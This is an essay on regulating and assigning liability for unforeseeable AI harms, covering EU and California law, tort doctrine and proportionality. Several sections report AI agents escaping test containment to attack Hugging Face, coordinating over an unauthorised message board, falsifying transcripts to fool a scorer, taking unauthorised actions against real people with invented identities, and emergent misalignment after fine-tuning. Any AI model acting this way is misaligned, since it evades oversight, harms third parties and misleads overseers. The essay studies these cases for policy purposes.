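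| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | "a foreseeable and material risk" |

Neither law defines "foreseeable". Article 3(13) comes closest, but it defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by referring to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which gives developers little help in deciding what is foreseeable.

Because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes the word "actual", a harm that has happened can count as systemic even if nobody could have foreseen it, and the provider then has to deal with it. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" has no such alternative (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A disaster of a wholly new kind would therefore fall outside that definition the first time, though a repeat would be foreseeable. California's reporting rules are broader, because a developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone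 whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks under point (a), and evaluate "other risks" that it discovers by monitoring the system in use under point (c). But point (d) requires protective measures only against the risks from point (a). Suppose monitoring shows that a hiring system gives lower scores to applicants who dictate their answers, which nobody had foreseen. On a literal reading, the provider must evaluate this problem but does not have to protect against it. A more sensible reading is that the problem becomes a known risk once the provider finds it, and so falls under point (a) in the next round, because the Article describes risk management as a continuous, repeated process.

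A lot also depends on how narrowly one describes the event. In the spring of 2026 nobody could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July. It was much easier to predict that agents might get out of a test and attack somebody. At the other extreme, "the model will have some bad effect" is always foreseeable, and a law that accepted this description would make developers responsible for everything. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Agents may get out of the test" suggests cutting the connection to the outside, whereas "something may go wrong" suggests nothing in particular. (Courts face the same problem when they decide who pays for an accident.)

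### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, it is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Both halves apply to AI models. Before release, Halden can change H3 freely, but only its testers have used it. A year later, Halden may know that H3 gives bad advice in some unexpected situation, but by then thousands of firms have built products on it. Users can also become attached to a model quickly. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

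Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover early and correct cheaply, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. Waiting for a test, by contrast, only helps with effects that the test can reveal. AI models that a company runs on its own computers do fairly well by Collingridge's standard, because the company can see how people use the models and replace them overnight. But the standard only matters if AI models surprise competent developers, and the evidence for that is mixed.

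### Emergent misalignment

The clearest example of an unforeseen effect comes from an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code, without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what its makers and users would want. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

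Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a security class. So the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that harms its user without saying so. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50 per cent of cases.

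Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), further training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers given by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then partly reversed the effect by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reducing the share to between 21 and 24 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions bring it out much more than others.

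This is about as close to an unforeseeable effect as AI research has come. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. A developer who caused the effect by accident in 2024 could fairly have said that no competent team would have expected it, but that excuse would fail now. Zhang and colleagues even found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps to predict how badly it will answer particular questions afterwards. An effect can thus go from unforeseeable to foreseeable but overlooked within a year or two, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a statute.

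### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

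Nobody at OpenAI predicted that this combination of changes would have this result. But the kind of effect was familiar, as researchers had been publishing studies of flattery by AI models for years and OpenAI's own staff had discussed it. The effect was therefore foreseeable in the sense used here, but OpenAI overlooked it and had no test for it among the checks that a new version had to pass.

### The attack on Hugging Face

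The attack of July 2026 began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of difficult hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send each other over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

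According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some exercises were impossible. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and soon found one. They believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

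AI systems had cheated on tests before, though it is hard to imagine anyone describing this scenario in advance. In its own account, OpenAI mentions a program from about ten years earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points. More recently, in late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on duty decided that the test needn't stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then agents were already outside their limits, and the attack was two weeks away. OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

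### The 122 test runs

Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

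These figures don't show how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs AISI's instructions wrongly made the task look impossible. AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But no one had told the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI had expected agents to use the internet to download tools, and says it didn't anticipate actions against people. That is believable for the invented identities but less convincing for unauthorised actions in general, because on 21 July, four days before the misbehaviour at AISI began, OpenAI had announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI concedes that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models became more capable.

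Of the four surprises, only emergent misalignment was clearly unforeseeable in kind as well as in detail. A duty limited to foreseeable risks would therefore have covered more of these events than their strangeness suggests. Developers would still have had to guess the details, but several measures make those guesses less important.

### Testing without a list

Emergent misalignment shows why Measure 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing. A developer who checked only the code that the retrained model wrote would have found it insecure and might have thought that this was the whole problem. Betley's team found the broader misalignment by asking the model about subjects other than programming.

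A developer may find a problem and still not act on it. Some of OpenAI's testers had said that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. Open-ended testing produces many such vague impressions, and a developer can't halt a release for every one. A duty could at least require the developer to record why it went ahead, so that a regulator could later check whether it had ignored a pattern.

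Open-ended tests are also dangerous themselves if the model can act, so they need containment. Both of the attacks in July arose from tests.

### Releasing in stages

The Code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. Admitting a few users first limits the damage from unforeseen effects, but it mostly reveals the common ones. Suppose H3 does something harmful and unexpected in one conversation in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. Halden would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. If it then opened H3 to everyone and people had 50 million conversations a day, about 500 cases would occur daily.

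A trial also fails if people like the harmful behavior, as they did with the flattery, and it can't reveal effects that appear only when a large part of society uses the same model. Staged release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Monitoring

Monitoring eventually caught three of the four surprises, all but the laboratory experiment. Complaints from users exposed the flattering update within days. At AISI, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test computer on 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. At OpenAI, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe, according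 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI did have a faster system, which reads the reasoning that models write down before they act, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans quite openly, but OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert in this case would therefore be weaker evidence that the system can catch incidents OpenAI hasn't already seen. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

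An alarm also has to change what people do. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This small reversal of the burden of proof would probably have helped more in June than a better detector. A law could require such a rule without specifying any particular danger.

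### Reporting incidents and near misses

Reports let developers learn from surprises they haven't had themselves. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The unauthorised internet access in May seems to qualify. If OpenAI had told other laboratories and AISI about it, they would have had about two months to reconsider their own tests before AISI's runs.

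The Code wouldn't clearly have required this. Samwald and colleagues list near misses among the reasons for a provider to review its framework or update its Model Report, and patterns of near misses belong in the report on a serious incident. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. If the model hasn't been released, there may be no Model Report to update, although a near miss with a similar model already on the market can count. A short, confidential notice to the AI Office would close this gap with fairly little work. The main objection is that companies might stop looking for near misses if they had to report them, so the notice shouldn't lead to a fine.

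Companies also need to keep records before anyone knows that the records matter. The Code warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI in early July, when staff repaired the affected service and the repair also erased the agents' message board. The agents had built a new one by 8 July.

A good incident report should explain why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, which a description of the break-in alone wouldn't have revealed. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

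### Containment

Containment requires the fewest predictions. If a test computer has no connection to the outside, the developer has little need to predict why an agent might attack someone. Such isolation would have stopped both attacks in July. The agents at AISI had internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and had tested the barrier, but the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Developers can't foresee every flaw in a barrier either, so they should keep a second one that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

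An agent without internet access can't show everything it could do with it, so AISI is building finer controls rather than disconnecting its tests completely, and will now require a reason each time it allows access. OpenAI found another easy improvement. The instructions and software around its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in a later version of the test. The company hadn't used these protections in the tests that went wrong because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them, but testing an unprotected model is a reason to contain it more securely.

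### Withdrawing a model

As a last resort, a developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o three days after releasing one that flattered users, and the rollback took about a day. Measure 4.2 of the Code includes withdrawal and recall among the steps a provider must take if the risk is no longer acceptable. For withdrawal to be practical, a developer has to keep an older version ready and warn business customers that it may switch them back. Otherwise, a hospital that depends on the model might suffer more from the withdrawal than from the fault.

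Publishing a model's weights removes this option, and the developer can't repair the published copies or see how people use them. Betley's experiment suggests that someone who retrained such a copy on a narrow set of bad examples could damage its behaviour everywhere else without noticing. The same can happen on a company's own retraining service, but there the company can close the account. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the ten gaps in British rules.

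The case for open weights is still strong. Outside researchers could reproduce emergent misalignment in Llama, and adjust the model's internal activity to reduce it, because Meta had published the weights. Only the company can do such work on a closed model. Open models therefore help people discover surprises, though they also make those surprises harder to undo. Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A firm can keep the exact version it has tested, and a fault in one company's service doesn't stop everyone at once.

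Defenders add that critics should compare an open model with what people can already get elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called the added risk the marginal risk, and found that research at the time was insufficient to establish it for most kinds of misuse. The comparison works well for known dangers but is less helpful for unknown ones, because nobody can compare risks they haven't identified.

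A model's age matters more here. If a similar model has been in wide use for two years, many of its surprises have probably appeared already, and publishing its weights adds little risk. A developer that publishes the weights of its newest model loses the ability to recall it when a recall is most likely to be needed. As a compromise, the Code suggests offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights later. The delay shows only what customers do with the safeguards in place, so testers should also attack a version without safeguards during that time.

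### What no measure covers

All these measures depend on somebody recognising the harm. Suppose people who use a model at work slowly lose the ability to check its answers. There would be no incident and probably few complaints, and after ten years it might be hard to say what had changed. Researchers could look for this effect because someone has now described it, but they can't measure everything about a society in case it turns out to matter.

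Monitoring also depends on honest records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications were small and meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the investigators had too much material to read themselves and had to leave much of it to unreliable AI agents. A more careful group of agents might leave records that looked entirely normal. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

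Unforeseen harms are hardest to cover when they are both sudden and permanent. Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal start to work only after something has gone wrong, which is soon enough to correct a chatbot that flatters its users but too late if the first accident is a pandemic. Containment and staged release can make such an accident less likely, but the only complete protection is not to build the model. Ignorance alone can't justify that, because every new technology has some unknown effects and the same argument would have stopped all of them. To go that far, a regulator needs some evidence that this model could do something irreversible, even if nobody can say how.

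## Who pays when the harm was unforeseeable?

If a model injures someone despite every precaution, the injured person bears the loss unless the law shifts it to somebody else. The law does this mainly through tort, which lets people sue over wrongful harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. In most tort cases the injured person must prove negligence, which depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. The cost of an unforeseeable harm therefore usually falls on the victims, their health insurers and the taxpayer.

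### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that isn't too remote. Foreseeability limits the claim both when the court judges the defendant's care and when it decides how much of the damage the defendant must pay for.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies the American judge Learned Hand's formula for the standard of care to AI developers. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose Halden could cut its test computers off from the internet for $50,000. If it doesn't, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $200,000, so Halden is careless if it leaves the connection open. But if no competent developer would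 have thought of such an attack, there is no probability to put into the formula, and Halden is not careless.

A developer can be liable even if other developers are equally lax. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, which would have picked up a storm warning, even though tugs commonly went without them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude from this case in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. The claimant's case is still hard to prove. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that "don't build the model" doesn't count as one under current American law.

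### The kind of harm and its route

The classic case on the extent of liability began in 1951, when the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, the waste lit the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators didn't have to pay for the fire because they could not reasonably have foreseen damage of that kind.

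In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him severely. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords ruled for the boy because the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the explosion was only an unusual way for a lamp to burn him.

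So the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its exact course need not be. Suppose Halden runs a hacking test with H3 and leaves the connection open. The agent escapes through the update service of an office printer and shuts down a clinic's computers, so a patient is treated too late. This resembles *Hughes*. After the incidents of 2026, an attack on outside computers was foreseeable, even though nobody had considered the route through the printer, and injured patients are an obvious result of disabling a clinic.

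The *Wagon Mound* better fits the case of a developer who, in early 2024, carelessly retrained a coding assistant on insecure code. That developer could have foreseen that hackers would steal its customers' data. If emergent misalignment instead led the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the injury would have been a different kind of harm from data theft, and the developer would probably not have had to pay for it.

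The outcome also depends on who sues. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire after all. The wharf's owners could not argue this, because it would have meant that their own welders were careless too. The Privy Council added that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk of serious damage when preventing it costs nothing, which gives the law of negligence a modest precautionary rule.

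### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant whose activity or product caused the harm is liable even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way. A developer would reply that the activity is common, since hundreds of millions of people use these systems. Training a frontier model is still uncommon, though.

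This type of strict liability still depends on foreseeability. The American definition requires a foreseeable risk, and English law has a similar limit. In 1993 the House of Lords rejected a water company's claim against a tannery whose spilled solvent had contaminated a well, because at the time of the spills nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage.

The other main type is liability for defective products. According to Mukherjee and Chang, American courts often refuse to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas. That may be changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies, distinguishing the design of its app from the content of the conversations.

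### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

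The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after its release.

The directive makes proof easier for claimants, since nobody outside Halden could easily explain why H3 failed. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order Halden to disclose its evidence, and if Halden refuses, the court presumes that H3 was defective. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Halden can rebut these presumptions, but it can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing out that a criminal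 exploited the defect.

The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, and a pensioner who lost her savings by following a chatbot's investment advice could not claim either.

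Bad medical advice is a harder case. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover "mere digital content". Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Halden could argue that H3's answers are like that newspaper's article. A claimant could reply that H3 is software, and that software lacks the safety patients are entitled to expect if it gives them dangerous advice.

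### The development-risk defence

Even under the new directive, Halden doesn't have to pay if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence is narrow. In 1997 the Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the industry usually knows, so a producer can't rely on its own ignorance. A single published experiment might be enough to defeat the defence.

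Under the old directive, only the knowledge available when the product entered circulation mattered. Under the new one, the court also considers knowledge that became available later, while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates is a form of control. Suppose Halden releases a tutoring app based on H3 in January 2027, H3 has a defect that nobody can yet discover, and in June researchers publish a way to detect it.

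- A student suffers harm in April. Halden can probably use the defence, and the student bears the loss.
- Another student suffers the same harm in September. Halden could have found the defect by then and corrected it, so the defence should fail.

Halden has some room to argue, because the directive puts "or" between the moment of release and the period of control. But if knowledge at release were always enough, the reference to later control would have very little effect.

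There is a related limit on another defence. A producer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after release, but it can't use this excuse if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer might therefore be tempted to give up control, for example by publishing a model's weights and never touching them again. This may not work, because the developer could still publish a corrected version, and the ability to do so may count as control. (The directive doesn't apply at all to free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity.)

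The best argument for making Halden pay the April student, who otherwise gets nothing, is that it can spread the loss across its customers. If the defect injures 20 people who each need €100,000, the total is €2 million, or 40 cents for each of five million customers. The argument against this is that nobody can prevent an undiscoverable defect, and insurers can't calculate a premium for it, so liability would discourage new products without making them much safer. That objection is more convincing for enormous losses than for ordinary injuries, where a large company hardly needs to know the exact risk in advance.

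Article 18 lets member states favour victims by keeping existing exclusions of the defence or introducing new ones for specific categories of products, provided the new ones serve the public interest and are proportionate. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the old directive. Hungary has limited its use for pharmaceuticals, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A state could in principle exclude the defence for frontier models too.

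### A late directive and a withdrawn one

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's November article listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 were under way, and 13, including France and Spain, reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft five days before it, Matheson reported.

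If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim may also be able to sue the state for the delay, but that is a poor substitute for suing Halden.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have helped companies as well as consumers. Antunes (2023), in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, describes its main tools as court-ordered disclosure and a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 and formally withdrew it later that year. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach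 To AI Liability*, sees this as part of a shift from liability towards rules that apply before any harm occurs. Companies like Hugging Face therefore still depend on national rules about fault, which differ between countries.

Britain isn't bound by the new directive but may move closer to it. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to treat AI systems as products while keeping the existing defences, with some changes for digital products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

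### Making developers pay for a catastrophe in advance

None of these rules would make a developer fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The developer would go bankrupt first, and in the worst case there would be no courts left. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such scenarios. He therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for these risks earlier, when a related but smaller accident leads to a lawsuit, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

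Suppose a way of training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same conduct also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reaches court, the judge could award $1 billion in punitive damages in that case. On average the developer would then pay $100 million, exactly the expected harm. In general,

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) / chance of a small accident that reaches court.

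The effect on the developer's choices could be large. Suppose it has $10 billion in assets and can't lose more than that. Without punitive damages, the catastrophe costs it at most $1 million on average. It would not spend $30 million on a safeguard that halves both dangers, which would save it only about $500,000 plus some ordinary compensation. Under Weil's rule, the safeguard cuts its expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would buy it.

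But the developer might find a different measure that halves the number of small accidents and does nothing about the catastrophe. If the award stayed at $1 billion, this measure would also save the developer $50 million, although society would be no safer from the catastrophe. Society might even be worse off, because it would have fewer warnings. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

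### Can it work?

The formula depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If a jury believes the chance was 1 in 1,000, the award in the example is $10 billion; if it believes 1 in a million, the award is $10 million. Expert witnesses could defend either figure. Awarding nothing treats the chance as zero, which is presumably too low. Still, it is harder to justify a court taking billions from a company on a rough guess than a regulator ordering another month of tests on one.

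American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that no precedent exists for basing them on a harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the small accident did $2 million of damage, punitive damages of $1 billion would be 500 times the compensation.

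A developer may also be unable to pay. If it has only $300 million, a 10% chance of a $1 billion award costs it at most $30 million on average. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with required coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't train or deploy the model until an insurer agreed to cover it. This gives some control to the insurer, which is more cautious because its own money is at stake. But insurers set premiums using past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If every insurer refused, the scheme would amount to a ban, and insurers rather than a government would decide when to lift it. Lawmakers would also have to change the law in the American states, including California, that don't allow insurance against punitive damages.

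Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. Kierans and colleagues describe how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the damage can exceed it, and somebody other than the industry has to bear the rest.

Making developers pay for all the harm their models do could deter useful work even without these difficulties, because developers usually receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model would bring the public $500 million in benefits, earn its developer $80 million and cause $100 million in expected harm. Society would gain $400 million if it were released, but the developer would lose $20 million, so it would withhold the model. Lawmakers could correct this with a subsidy, but they would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the risks.

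A compensation fund avoids some of these problems because it can pay victims without anyone first proving the probability of a catastrophe. The new EU directive allows national funds, preferably financed without public money, to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable under the directive. Such a fund could therefore pay the April student whose claim failed because of the development-risk defence. A representative of Germany's consumer federation suggested such a fund if experience shows a need, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Antunes considers funds necessary for high-risk AI. However, a fund does little to make any particular developer careful unless riskier developers pay more into it.

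### Do a developer's own tests count against it?

A developer will find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable if its own staff predicted it. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1981 case about the Ford Pinto, in which a California court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew the car's fuel system was dangerous. They argue that courts should use an AI system's logs and risk scores in a similar way. If H3's safety filter flagged a type of conversation as likely to cause serious distress and Halden did nothing, a court could treat Halden as having known about the danger.

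This is fair when the warning is specific and somebody could have acted on it. It is less fair if a filter raises a million alerts a day and a lawyer later picks out the one that came true. Mukherjee and Chang also want courts to count the knowledge in a model's training data, but they leave it to the courts to set limits. A frontier model's training data covers nearly every danger that people have described, so without strict limits almost nothing would be unforeseeable.

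This probably does not give developers much reason to skip ordinary tests. American product law treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, and the EU's development-risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so Halden gains little by staying ignorant. Kierans and colleagues add that good safety records can help a developer prove that it was careful, which is true of a developer that acts on what it finds.

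The incentive to avoid testing is worse for unusual, exploratory tests, which no court would have blamed Halden for skipping. If such a test turns up a vague but alarming result and Halden releases the model anyway, a court could use the record to find negligence where it would otherwise have found an innocent surprise, or recklessness where it would have found negligence. These are also the tests most likely to uncover effects that nobody has thought of. Lawmakers could require some of these tests, or stop certain records from being used as proof of fault, much as American courts generally refuse to accept a later repair as proof that the original product was defective.

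### Why liability can't replace earlier duties

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be at the centre of AI governance. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. His main argument is that liability directly addresses the underlying problem that developers impose risks on other people. It also leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models better than a legislature does.

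His scheme depends on small accidents happening before a large one. Weil accepts that it wouldn't work well if such warnings are rare, or if the people in charge expect them to be. A developer whose first serious accident is a pandemic will not by then have paid the damages that were meant to make it careful. Courts are also slow. A lawsuit over H3 could easily take three years, and Halden might release several more models in that time. If a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or arises from several companies' models reacting to each other, claimants may be unable to prove who caused it.

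Duties before release help with all of these problems and also make later lawsuits easier. Under the new EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A patient who could show that Halden had skipped a mandatory safeguard of this kind would not need to explain what went wrong inside H3.

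## How does proportionality limit precautionary duties?

Duties before release protect people but also impose burdens. Testing delays useful products, and filters block some honest users along with criminals. Under the principle of proportionality, a public authority may impose a burden only if it helps achieve a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim and isn't excessive. The principle binds the EU's lawmakers as well as its regulators, so a developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a disproportionate order.

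### The four steps

The Court of Justice gave a classic version of the proportionality test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Lawyers usually divide the test into four questions. Suppose the Commission orders Halden, the invented developer, to add a filter to its model H3 so that criminals can't use the model for hacking.

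1. Is the aim legitimate? Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks is. Protecting one of Halden's competitors isn't.
2. Is the measure suitable? The filter has to contribute to the aim, though it needn't stop every attack. A filter that any teenager can get round in a minute would fail.
3. Is the measure necessary? If the Commission could protect hospitals equally well by limiting H3's most dangerous functions to vetted security firms, and this would burden Halden less, it must choose that.
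4. Is the balance acceptable? Even the mildest effective measure fails if its disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim, for instance if the filter made H3 useless to programmers and prevented only a few pranks.

The third question, necessity, excludes less than people often assume, because a less burdensome alternative counts only if it is equally effective. A cheaper filter that stops 90 per cent of attacks doesn't make one that stops 98 per cent unnecessary. Halden has to argue instead that the extra 8 percentage points aren't worth the extra burden, which is a question of balance.

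### Weighing a risk of unknown size

Weighing a burden against the harm it prevents is easy when the risk is known. If a filter costs €1 million a year and prevents 500 frauds that average €10,000 each, it saves €5 million and is clearly worth having. Nobody can do this calculation for a biological weapon, because the chance of harm is unknown. A regulator can't justify any burden if it treats that chance as zero, but it can justify almost any burden if it assumes the worst.

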